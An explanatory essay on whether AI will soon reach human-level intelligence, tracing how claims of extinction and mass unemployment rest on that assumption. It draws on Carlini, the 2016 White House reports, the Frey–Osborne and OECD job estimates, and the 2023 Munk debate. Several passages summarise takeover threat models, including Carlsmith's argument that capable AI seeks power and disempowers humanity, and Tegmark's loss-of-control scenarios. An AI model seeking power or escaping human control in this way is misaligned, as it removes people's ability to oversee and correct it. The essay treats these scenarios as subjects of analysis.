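# The assumption that present AI methods will soon reach human-level intelligence, and why it is challenged in some claims and not in others

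## What the assumption says and how a claim can rest on it

Two common claims in public debate are that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity and that it will do all our work. Both depend on machines becoming roughly as capable as people, if not more so, because a less capable machine could not overpower every human institution or fill every human occupation. For either claim to be true of people now living, such machines would also have to arrive fairly soon.

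The assumption has three parts: that AI will reach human-level intelligence, that present methods will get it there, and that this will happen within years or a decade or so. Human-level intelligence means matching people across intellectual work generally. Present methods are large neural networks, which learn from data and from rewards for good answers (reinforcement learning). Developers improve them mainly by adding computation and refining existing techniques.

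A person can accept one part of the assumption and reject another. An engineer may expect machines to match people within ten years, but only after someone discovers a principle that today's networks lack. Her colleague may think today's networks will get there, but in eighty years. The two parts are still connected, because the date is harder to predict if present methods are not enough. If they are enough, the remaining work is engineering and past trends offer some basis for a date, but no trend shows when someone will discover a new principle. People who doubt the methods therefore tend to doubt the date too, though the reverse need not be true.

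The level divides people too. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, an essay he wrote in the week between leaving Google and joining the AI developer Anthropic, expected language models to start displacing workers within two to five years. He put at least a 10% chance on US unemployment above 10% within five years if legislators and society do nothing. Yet he denied that models would any time soon "Pareto dominate" a human, that is, be better or more valuable in every possible way. So he accepts present methods and an early date for a level high enough to cost many people their jobs, and rejects the early date for the highest level of all. (That highest level is above human-level intelligence in the sense just given, since a machine could match people at intellectual work and still lack some merit of a particular person. Carlini's denial is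 compatible with the assumption.)

The assumption isn't pessimistic in itself either. Carlini sorts participants in the AI debate by how capable they expect the models to become and by how much they worry. Those who expect AI to cure diseases and make everyone rich are at the same end of the capability scale as those who expect it to kill everyone.

### Names for the level

Several terms are used for human-level machine intelligence, and they do not all mean the same thing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common public name, but it has no agreed definition. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, describes AGI as systems that perform well across a wide range of tasks, similar to humans. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether an existing chatbot fits that description.

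Survey researchers wanted a firmer definition. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They meant to capture the widely discussed idea of human-level AI, but their bar is higher than that name suggests, because "every task" includes physical work and the machines must be cheaper as well as better. An earlier survey had used the same term for a lower bar, which a machine could meet by matching a typical person in most professions. Two people can therefore give different dates for HLMI without disagreeing about the future of AI.

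Grace and colleagues also defined full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The two definitions look nearly equivalent, but experts expect them to be met at very different dates. Full automation in this sense concerns what is feasible, so a country could reach it with its whole workforce still employed.

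Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. It appears more often in warnings about extinction than in forecasts about jobs. A claim that depends on it needs the further assumption that AI will go from matching people to far surpassing them.

### Presuppositions and unstated premises

People sometimes rely on the assumption without asserting it. Someone who asks "When AI does all the work, who will be paid?" makes no claim about progress in AI, but treats it as settled that AI will do all the work. Linguists call this presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes it as the way speakers mark information as taken for granted, separate from their main point. Many ordinary constructions do this, including clauses that begin with "before", "after" and similar time words.

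The usual test for whether a sentence assumes something is to deny the sentence, or turn it into a question, and see whether the assumption remains. Suppose someone says, "When AI does all the work, the owners of the machines will get the money." An opponent says that when AI does all the work, the owners will not get the money. A third person asks whether they will. All three expect AI to do all the work and differ only about the money. By contrast, "AI will wipe out humanity" implies that AI will become powerful enough to do so, but "AI will not wipe out humanity" does not, because the speaker may think AI will always be too weak. Here the capability is part of what the first speaker asserts, so denying the sentence can also deny the capability.

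Whether a claim presupposes or asserts that AI will reach human-level intelligence depends on its wording, not its topic. The question "When superintelligence arrives, will it spare us?" presupposes it, while the forecast "AI will do all the work by 2040" asserts it. Replacing "when" with "if" usually leaves open whether AI will become that capable.

A presupposition can become part of a conversation even if the listeners had not agreed to it beforehand. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of how this happens in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). When a speaker says something that is acceptable only given a presupposition not yet in place, the presupposition takes effect at that moment, within certain limits, if nobody objects. Lewis called this accommodation. His example is "Even George Lakoff could win", which requires that George is not a leading candidate. A listener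 can protest ("What do you mean, *even* George?"), but if nobody does, George's poor chances become common ground. In the same way, a panellist who answers the question about pay with "the shareholders", or with "everyone, through a basic income", helps make the end of human work something the panel takes as given.

Lewis notes that the parties to a conversation may take something for granted only for the sake of argument, so the panellist's answer is weak evidence of what she believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, linguists have also often observed that accommodation works only where the new information is not contentious or otherwise remarkable. By that standard, the idea that machines will arrive that do all human work should provoke an objection. A listener who stays silent may be politely waiting for a better moment, or may no longer find the idea remarkable.

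An unstated premise, by contrast, is a step that an argument requires but the speaker leaves out, and the wording need not hint at it. Plumer (2016), in *Presumptions, Assumptions, and Presuppositions of Ordinary Arguments*, says that a presupposition belongs to a single statement within an argument, while an assumption belongs to the reasoning as a whole. His earlier paper, *Necessary Assumptions*, uses an example from a law school admission test. A railroad that combines freight and commuter service serves neither group of customers well, so a railroad that wants to be a successful business must concentrate on one of them. The missing step is that a railroad that serves its customers badly will not succeed. No word in the passage presupposes this, but if it is false, the conclusion does not follow.

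The equivalent for AI might be "Language models improve every year, so nobody should train as a translator." The speaker leaves unstated that the improvement will continue, and that it will go far enough within a working life to make the training worthless. She need not also be assuming that machines will match people at everything. Plumer makes the same point about the railroad. The broader claim that *no business* succeeds if it serves customers badly would also fill the gap, but nothing in the passage justifies attributing it to the author. Trudy Govier's chapter *The Problem of Missing Premises* warns more generally that a critic can always make an argument watertight by adding premises, and can easily attribute to its author sweeping claims that are much easier to attack than what the author wrote. Treating everyone who predicts layoffs as a believer in human-level AI would be a mistake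 of this kind.

### Removing the assumption from the two arguments

On Plumer's criterion, a proposition is an assumption of an argument only if the rest of the argument could not be fully cogent if that proposition were false. This suggests a removal test, in which we stop granting the assumption, without having to believe it is false, and check whether the conclusion still follows, follows only in a weaker form, or no longer follows.

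For extinction, a detailed version of the argument is that of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, whose premises *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists in an appendix. In simplified form:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion, and that also make plans and understand their own situation.
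2. It will be harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do.
3. Some of these systems will seek power, and will gain enough of it to disempower humanity.
4. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

One reason for step 2 is that people find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI to do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* adds that AI systems are likely to adopt intermediate goals that help them reach whatever final goal they have, and that power is useful for most goals.

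Without step 1, the argument gives no reason to think that the machines in the remaining steps will ever be built, so its conclusion fails. Of the assumption's three parts, the argument needs only the level of ability. Carlsmith's version of that level differs from human-level intelligence because the systems must beat the best humans, but only at certain tasks. A machine that could plan better than any general would qualify even if it could not run a kitchen. The argument does not need the methods or the date, because the reasoning from step 1 to step 4 is the same whether or not the machines are neural networks, and whether they arrive in 2030 or 2130. Without the date, however, it supports only the weaker claim that AI could one day destroy humanity. That may still justify research and preparation, but it is a poor basis for emergency measures this year.

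One extinction argument does not depend on step 1. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* separates the danger of AI with its own goals from the danger of accident and misuse, for instance AI that helps someone create a new and highly lethal pathogen. That AI would need great skill in biology but perhaps little else, so the argument does not require human-level intelligence, though it then relies on a premise about biology that needs separate evidence.

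The argument for the end of work can run like this:

1. Machines will be able to do every existing occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.
2. Employers who compete on cost will therefore choose machines.
3. Machines will also be better and cheaper at any new occupation that appears.
4. So there will be no paid work left for people.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is slightly too strong, because some customers will pay extra for a human to do the work. Carlini accepts this for expensive restaurants but thinks it accounts for a tiny fraction of jobs. Laws could also keep people in jobs that a machine could do.

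Steps 1 and 3 both state that AI will reach the assumed level, step 1 for existing jobs and step 3 for new ones. Without them, the only remaining premise is that employers will use machines wherever machines are cheaper and good enough. That implies that some jobs will go, perhaps a great many, but not that all will. It also leaves room for the familiar reply to fears of automation, that displaced workers have always found other work. Carlini answers that this was true of people in the aggregate and over time, but that many individuals lost their jobs and never found new ones. This is a serious answer, but it concerns hardship during a transition, and only step 3 rules out the new jobs themselves.

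Carlini's example of a bank shows how little the weaker claim requires. Banks make callers go through layers of automated menus because menus are cheaper than staff. Carlini says he has no idea whether a language model that handles perhaps 70% of ordinary questions would be helpful, but the bank may install one anyway because it would also be cheaper than staff.

### Carlini's ordering of harms by capability

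Carlini places AI harms on a single spectrum by how good models would have to be for each to occur. His reference point is the models of March 2025.

| Harm | Capability that Carlini thinks it requires |
|---|---|
| Phishing and similar attacks on a large scale | Not much beyond the models of March 2025 |
| Mass surveillance | Probably slightly better models |
| Mass unemployment | Quite a bit better models |
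| A catastrophe caused by one person, such as a bioweapon; AI that eliminates humanity | Models that dominate humans at basically every task |

Phishing comes first because the obstacle to it is cost. To write a convincing fraudulent email, a human criminal has to spend hours or days researching the victim, and a model could do that research for a tiny fraction of the price. This argument doesn't depend on the assumption, and later the same year Carlini wrote in *Are large language models worth it?* that language models were already harming people.

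The two statements about extinction and work belong near the top of this spectrum. Mass unemployment is lower down, because millions of people can lose their jobs long before machines can do every job. So the result of the removal test depends on whether a claim is strong or weak, and each subject has claims of both kinds. A sceptic may be consistent in accepting a warning about layoffs and rejecting one about extinction, but she is inconsistent if she accepts that all work will end and rejects extinction because human-level AI is far off.

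One of Carlini's harms fits the ordering badly because it comes from what models *cannot* do. He expects companies to deploy models in jobs the models cannot do, partly to save money and partly because managers believe the hype. Landlords already use such systems to screen tenants, and rejected applicants have no way of learning why. Even if the assumption is false, people could lose their jobs if enough employers acted on it.

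The spectrum orders capabilities, but Carlini concludes from it that extinction is less likely than the lesser harms and would come after them. The spectrum alone doesn't fully support that conclusion. A model good enough to cause mass unemployment might exist for years without causing it, because employers are slow to adopt it or governments intervene. Carlini concedes that his case depends on a slow takeoff, a fairly long interval between the first generally capable models and superhuman ones. If AI systems took over the research that produces better AI systems (recursive self-improvement), that interval might shrink to days or weeks, and the lesser harms would give no useful warning. He thinks this scenario is unlikely.

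His proposal to the sceptics avoids the dispute about timing because it is conditional. He asks them to agree that if models become highly capable, things could go very badly and some controls would be sensible. He compares this to his own willingness to promise almost anything if someone conclusively proves the earth is flat. A sceptic can agree without conceding anything about the methods, the date or the level of intelligence reached, though she may then see no reason to spend money on the controls now.

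## The White House reports of 2016: job losses planned for, superintelligence set aside

Governments also have to decide whether to spend money now on a danger that may be far off. The White House under President Barack Obama addressed this question in two reports, published ten weeks apart in late 2016. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published in October by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy, surveyed the field and advised that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), published in December by the Executive Office of the President, examined jobs and warned that "policymakers must be prepared for a range of potential outcomes", including hardship for millions of workers.

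The two conclusions can look like a double standard, because together they imply that AI will be strong enough to take people's jobs but too weak to endanger people. Whether this is a double standard depends on how capable each report assumed AI would become.

### Why the Council set superintelligence aside

The Council separated Narrow AI, which handles specific applications such as translation or image recognition, from General AI, a hypothetical system at least as intelligent as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. According to the Council, private-sector experts agreed that General AI was at least decades away, and its own Committee on Technology shared that view. The president's science adviser, John Holdren, and chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote in the cover letter that such machines were very unlikely within 20 years.

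Part of the Council's case was that researchers had tried for decades to reach General AI by extending narrow systems and had made little headway, because each application seemed to need its own methods. The Council also pointed to the field's record of overoptimism. Herbert Simon, one of its pioneers, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, and it took forty. The Council did not rule General AI out, and a footnote gave expert estimates of its arrival ranging from 2030 to centuries away. The argument about methods is weaker now that a single language model can translate, summarise and write computer code, but the forecast runs until 2036.

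The Council had another argument, which seems at first not to depend on the date. In the near to medium term, it held, the government should adopt almost the same policies whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already causes, and fund research on the longer-term ones. But that holds only if there is time. A government that expected superintelligence within five years might want restrictions on AI development that it would otherwise have no reason to impose. (By September 2026 the White House had a voluntary accord with AI companies that named superintelligence in its title.)

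In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard mocked the Council's remark that many people compare the promise of AI to advances in mobile computing. He evidently preferred to compare it to the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew better and did not want to alarm the public.

### What the December report planned for

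Holdren and Smith also signed the cover letter of the December report, with three colleagues. It repeated the October letter's forecast but called machines of broadly human-level intelligence "unlikely" within 20 years, rather than "very unlikely". Both letters predicted that machines would still match and exceed people on more and more tasks, and planning for job losses required only this second prediction.

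The Executive Office of the President expected job losses to fall mainly on low-paid workers. Using one of the estimates explained below, the president's economists found that automation would put pressure on 83% of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, compared with 4% of those paying more than $40. They also calculated that self-driving vehicles could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs, excluding any new jobs created, though they thought the change might take decades. The proposed remedies included training, help with job searches, stronger unemployment insurance and more investment in AI itself.

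The Executive Office noted that most of the measures for workers would be important regardless of AI-driven automation. The Council had reasoned the same way, preferring policies that are worth having whichever forecast turns out to be right. The government appeared to be acting on the forecast of job losses because the policies it preferred there were about jobs, and to be ignoring the forecast of superintelligence because the policies there were largely about other things, such as privacy.

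The Executive Office treated the strong claim about work much as it treated superintelligence. In a box headed "The End of Work?", it considered whether AI might replace people in most of what they do, so that society would need a way other than wages to distribute income. It called this scenario speculative and said the aim of including it was to encourage discussion.

### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

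The December report put the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or two at 9% to 47%. The higher figure comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), a study by an economist and a machine-learning researcher at Oxford.

They started from O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor that describes what each occupation involves. They matched its categories to the official employment figures and dropped those with missing data, which left 702 occupations covering about 138 million jobs.

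With a group of machine-learning researchers, they then labelled 70 of these occupations by hand as automatable (1) or not (0). For each occupation, they asked whether people could specify its tasks well enough, given plenty of data, for state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment to perform them. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and they labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

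To rate the remaining jobs, Frey and Osborne needed a theory of what makes a job hard to automate. They argued that it was already largely possible to automate almost any task, given enough data, unless it involved one of three engineering bottlenecks. They used nine O\*NET characteristics to measure these bottlenecks.

| Bottleneck | Job characteristics used to measure it | A job it protects |
|---|---|---|
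| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; work in cramped spaces | Surgeon |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; knowledge of fine arts | Fashion designer |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others | Public relations specialist |

Each occupation was therefore represented by nine numbers. O\*NET's examples of manual dexterity range from screwing in a light bulb, to packing oranges quickly, to performing open-heart surgery.

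The next step used a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that learns from labelled examples. It gives each occupation a hidden score *f*, which can be any number, and converts the score into a probability of automation:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives about 88%. The method assumes that occupations with similar characteristics have similar scores, so a job gets a high score if it resembles those marked 1 and a low score if it resembles those marked 0. A job unlike any of the 70 gets a probability near 50%. The characteristics can also interact, so that one matters only when another is high.

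Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the hand labels and having it predict the other half. They repeated this a hundred times with different halves. Its average score was 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, which means that, given one job labelled automatable and one labelled not, it ranked them correctly about nine times out of ten. So the labels followed a consistent pattern in the nine characteristics. They could still be wrong, because a classifier trained on labels from a panel with mistaken but consistent ideas about robots would score just as well. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that nobody can check whether an occupation is automatable until someone automates it.

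Finally, they added up employment in all occupations with a probability above 0.7, which came to 47% of the US total. Another 19% was in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% was in those below 0.3. The high-risk group included most workers in transport, logistics and office support. The 47% is therefore the share of employment above a chosen cut-off, not the chance that a given worker will lose her job or an expected number of losses.

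The calculation does not produce a date, because the labelling question was about existing equipment and the classifier's probabilities are not tied to any year. Frey and Osborne gave a timescale only in the text, writing that the jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, which would depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. As a warning about predictions in this field, they cited the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who claimed in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away.

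### Why the OECD's figure was 9%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) got a much lower figure in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, a working paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Frey and Osborne had assumed that machines take over whole occupations. But people with the same job title do different tasks, and many occupations in the high-risk group include a good deal of work that is hard to automate. Arntz and colleagues therefore allowed for differences in individual workers' tasks, and found that machines could take over 9% of jobs on average across 21 countries, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. Even the Austrian figure is only about a quarter of Frey and Osborne's 47%, so the choice of countries cannot explain much of the gap.

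A school-bus driver also looks after the children, and someone would still have to do that on a self-driving bus. In the December report, the president's economists therefore counted only 30% to 40% of school-bus drivers' jobs as threatened, against 80% to 100% for drivers of heavy trucks.

The estimate also depends on the cut-off for counting a job as at risk. A later OECD study found that 14% of jobs across 32 countries had at least a 70% chance of automation and a further 32% had a chance between 50% and 70%, according to a press report reposted by the Center for Jobs. A 50% cut-off would therefore have put 46% of jobs at risk under the task-based method, almost exactly the Oxford figure.

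### Removing human-level AI from the estimates

Both estimates hold without the assumption that human-level AI will arrive, and the 47% depends on its not arriving during the period. Frey and Osborne expected a wave of automation followed by a slowdown, because they thought engineers were unlikely to overcome the three bottlenecks fully within a decade or two. They therefore rated a third of employment as low-risk. They briefly considered whole brain emulation (copying a human brain into software) and judged it unlikely in that period, but added that its effect on employment would probably be vast. If human-level AI did arrive, surgeons and fashion designers would no longer be at low risk.

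The estimates assume that engineers will keep extending machine learning and robotics to tasks for which there is enough data, which the Council also expected. The warning about superintelligence assumes a much higher level of ability, which the Council doubted would come soon. The two reports were therefore consistent, though someone who thinks General AI was closer than the Council believed can still fault its forecast.

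### From "at risk" to "will disappear"

People who repeated the figure tended to drop its qualifications, and this began inside the White House. The Executive Office said a panel of experts had classified the occupations, although the experts had labelled only 70 of the 702. Its summary of the method replaced the "unspecified number of years" with "roughly the next decade or two". In one passage, it changed 47% of employment to almost 50% of occupations, which is a different quantity because some occupations employ far more people than others. According to the report's opening paragraph, AI-driven changes have "the potential to disrupt" the livelihoods of millions of Americans. When the White House (2016) announced the report, it used the same sentence with "will also disrupt" instead.

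The technology site Notebookcheck went further in *White House report on AI urges preparations for large-scale unemployment*. The article first correctly describes the range of 9% to 47% as jobs under threat, but its next sentence warns that "even a 9% drop would be devastating" to those affected, which treats jobs that machines might be able to do as jobs lost. The Verso Books essay *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?* recalls a wave of journalism and policy commentary after 2013 that warned of mass technological unemployment. Some retellings were careful, such as the NZ Herald's, which explained that the Oxford study was about how much work technology could take over if cost were no factor.

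Concluding that 47% of jobs will disappear because 47% are at risk requires assuming that employers will use the machines wherever they can, that laws and customers will let them, and that the tasks left over will not make up a job. Predicting mass unemployment also requires assuming that the displaced workers will find no other work. That last assumption is a large one. According to the December report, US businesses that shrink or close destroy about 6% of the country's jobs every three months. Over two years that adds up to roughly 47%, yet employment rises because other businesses create slightly more jobs. The Executive Office warned that the economy might cope less well if the losses came quickly or fell on occupations that are hard to leave.

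That could produce a few painful years without human-level AI. Lasting unemployment is the strong claim about work, and it requires something close to human-level AI. Commentators who turned the 47% into a forecast of permanent joblessness relied on a premise that the White House had called unlikely for the next 20 years. They could cite the White House and an Oxford study, although neither had made that forecast.

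### The authors' reappraisal

After ChatGPT arrived, Frey and Osborne reconsidered their estimate in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2024), which they completed in 2023. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary, they thought the new models had widened the scope of automation but would also make many jobs easier for people with lower skills. They expected that firms would mostly keep a human involved, because the models confidently produce false information.

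By 2023 their view of the social bottleneck had changed. In 2013 they had supported it partly by noting that chat programs could not pass for human even in plain text. Ten years later they thought remote jobs were more open to automation and expected face-to-face communication skills to gain value. They still considered creativity a bottleneck to automation, at least for the models of 2023. Frey told Fortune (2023) that generative AI suits "sequels rather than breakthroughs", because someone who wants an entirely new thing cannot tell the machine what to aim for. But they expected creative professionals to face more competition and lower wages, according to the Oxford Internet Institute.

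Counted from 2013, "a decade or two" ends somewhere between 2023 and 2033. The Verso essay points out that no labour-market catastrophe had occurred by 2020, which counts against the commentators who had predicted one. It counts for little against Frey and Osborne, since they had estimated only what machines could do. The same caution makes their 47% very hard to refute with employment figures. (Newer estimates for language models often measure exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, though a critic in the New Statesman complained that one prominent paper reused the Oxford study's faulty techniques.)

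A better check is which jobs machines have turned out to be good at, and by that standard the 2013 ranking looks doubtful. It put low-paid workers with little education most at risk, but much of the remote work that Frey and Osborne later singled out is well-paid office work. In 2013 they also expected truck driving to be automated soon, but by 2023, according to Fortune, they counted the open road among the places where AI still handled surprises poorly.

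## The Munk debate of 2023: an extinction claim disputed over its date

In 2016 the White House said human-level machines were decades away and advised officials to let superintelligence have little effect on policy. By contrast, on 30 May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, also signed it.

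The sentence gives no date and does not mention how the AI would work. It also presupposes the risk, because someone who denies that mitigating it should be a global priority still grants that it exists. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the preamble mentioned "important and urgent risks", which hints at timing. Yet Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said it was "not too early" to put guardrails in place, which suggests the danger may be some way off.

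Three weeks later, on 22 June, the Munk Debates, a public debate series in Toronto, asked an audience to vote on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio spoke for it with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had led a public call for a pause in AI development. Their opponents were Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and the third winner of the same Turing Award, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute. This motion didn't specify a date or a method either.

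### What the four debaters argued

The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four debaters before they went on stage, and The Hub, a Canadian outlet, published the transcripts. Tegmark's basic claim was that people could lose control of machines much smarter than themselves. He described three ways this could end in extinction. An AI might pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, or a person who wants to kill as many people as possible might use an obedient one. In the third scenario, companies, armies and governments that keep humans in charge would lose to competitors that hand decisions to machines, until people had neither control nor any economic use. There, the end of human work is a step towards extinction, so the scenario also depends on the strong claim about jobs.

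Bengio also feared misuse and loss of control. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind about the danger, and he attributed their advances to more computation and data rather than new science. He did not think these advances were enough for human-level intelligence, because the models still lacked deliberate reasoning, which he said researchers might supply in a few years or in decades.

LeCun treated safety as an engineering problem. He argued that nobody had yet invented the design that would lead to human-level AI, so asking how to make it safe was like asking how to make turbojets safe in 1930. He expected engineers to build such machines gradually, test them while they were still much less intelligent than people, and give them no desire to dominate. If the machines could not be made safe, he thought people would not build them, just as they had given up on nuclear-powered cars. He also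 argued that criminals with powerful AI would face a better-funded majority with more powerful AI.

Mitchell said that present systems have no desires, and that people see minds in them because they use human language. The systems learn from text, while people also learn by acting on the world from infancy. She thought a malicious user was the only plausible route to catastrophe, and that society's many layers of institutions and technology would protect it even then. She could not say what AI would be like in 500 years.

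### The audience vote

According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023), 67% of the audience supported the motion before the debate and 33% opposed it. 92% said they were prepared to change their minds. The voting system then failed, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. The video shows 61% in favour after the debate, but a reader of von Wendt's post relayed a later count of 64% from the organisers' page.

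Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the organisers' record, now gives a swing of 3 points and names LeCun and Mitchell's side as the winner. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, put the gain at 4 points, and the difference may be rounding. Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the figures do not show this, because the swing would also be 3 points if 20% had moved one way and 17% the other.

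Nobody has said how many people answered the email, so the two votes may come from different groups. A shift this small is poor evidence that either side persuaded anyone. A clear majority of voters accepted the motion both times.

### Byrnes's analysis: a motion without a date

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agreed with the motion, complained in *Munk AI debate* (Byrnes, 2023) that all four speakers and the moderator kept changing the subject. He pointed out that the motion mentioned no line of research or period of time, yet the speakers repeatedly argued about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether large language models would lead to it. He summarised their positions on these two questions roughly as follows.

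| Debater | When such AI might arrive | Part played by language models | Existential threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and Tegmark | Superhuman AI in perhaps 5 to 20 years | A large part of the reason to expect it | Yes |
| LeCun | Human-level AI in perhaps 5 to 20 years | None, but other machine-learning research could get there | No, because people will solve the problem |
| Mitchell | Not in the foreseeable future | None, and LeCun's own research programme will fail too | No |

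LeCun's dates are much the same as his opponents', so the date cannot be why he opposed them. His denial of the motion relies heavily on present methods failing to reach human-level intelligence. He told Griffiths that systems like ChatGPT are "intrinsically unsafe", and that they would still be unsafe if developers could reach that level by enlarging them. He did not believe that they could, and he bet that such systems would disappear within five years, by 2028. If present methods succeed, his own view implies that the resulting machines will be dangerous, and his case then depends on his confidence that people will decline to build or use them.

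Mitchell's case against the extinction claim depended mainly on when superhuman AI would arrive. *Munk Debate on AI*, a short commentary on the event, takes her central view to be that such AI is too far off to take seriously now, and quotes her objection to "unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI". Her point about the resilience of society would apply whenever the machines arrived. But she offered it mainly against people misusing AI, and it is less convincing against machines that outperform the institutions meant to contain them.

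In an earlier podcast debate, she faced Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, over whether the quest for true AI was one of the great existential risks "of our time", a motion that mentioned time only vaguely. In *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks* (2021), Munk Debates described the worried side as saying that superintelligent machines were "not far off", and its opponents as saying that AI was "nowhere close" to human understanding and might never come close. The 2023 motion did not mention time, but the debaters still disagreed about it.

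To show that the date was beside the point, Byrnes asked readers to imagine that astronomers had found a giant meteor on course to hit the earth in 2123. Nobody, he thought, would object to calling it an existential threat. He aimed this at his own side too, because he felt that Bengio had come close to conceding that anyone worried about AI must expect it within 20 years. (In the interview Bengio had said the reverse, that the work should start "whether it's three years or 30 years".)

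Byrnes's position shows that someone can doubt present methods without ruling out human-level AI soon. He agreed with Mitchell that language models were a dead end, but still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years above 10%. Other researchers were already working on causal reasoning, built-in knowledge of physics and more exotic ideas, and nobody could know what the field would be doing in 2040. He thought it unreasonable to be 99% confident either that an AI milestone was more than 30 years away or that it was less.

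One reader objected that people would believe in the meteor because several space agencies would independently confirm it and publish their calculations, whereas no comparable groups back the forecasts about AI. This criticism is fair. The example shows that something can be a threat even if its date is distant, but it also assumes that the meteor is coming, and for AI that is part of what Mitchell disputes.

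Byrnes's second example is better suited to the uncertainty. Suppose astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships getting closer each year. No tested mathematical model could give the probability that the aliens would wipe us out, but calling it negligible would be wrong. This answers someone who demands a validated model before discussing the risk at all, but not someone who says we have no comparable evidence that dangerous AI is approaching.

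### Extinction without human-level AI

Mitchell, as von Wendt summarised her view, was confident that AI would remain below human level for a long time. That would rule out an existential threat during that time only if AI had to reach human level to pose one. Andrew Critch and David Krueger had argued in 2020 that it did not, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), a research agenda. They based their analysis on "prepotence", their term for the property of an AI technology whose deployment would change the earth at least as much as humanity has, and which humanity could not stop.

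The definition refers to a technology's effects and leaves open how it thinks. A system could lack many human abilities and still be prepotent if it were good enough at one thing, such as copying itself faster than people could destroy the copies. Invasive species and viruses do something like this on a smaller scale, with little or no intelligence. If a prepotent technology altered the atmosphere or the food supply in ways people cannot survive, humanity would die out even if no machine had ever matched people at intellectual work in general.

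Critch and Krueger meant the idea to remain useful even if researchers abandoned present methods, so it assumes neither those methods nor human-level intelligence. It does not show that a machine humanity cannot stop is likely. Such a machine would need some formidable ability, and a sceptic can reasonably ask which one, how a developer would build it, and when. But she can't dismiss the possibility just by listing things that people do better than machines.

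### The same dispute in 2014 and 2016

Byrnes was repeating a point that the people most worried about AI had been making for years. In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, he said the first mistake was to believe that the case for acting now assumes human-level AI is coming soon. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the book *Superintelligence*, expected it later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted work on safety to start early because they thought it would need several decades of research and coordination.

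Muehlhauser relied instead on a premise about how long the preparation would take, so he didn't need to assume an early date. He admitted that this premise might be wrong. The technical problems might look less daunting after a few more decades of AI research, or countries might cooperate as they had over the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

Two years later Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, asked experts when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses, 41% of the people he approached:

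| Answer | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

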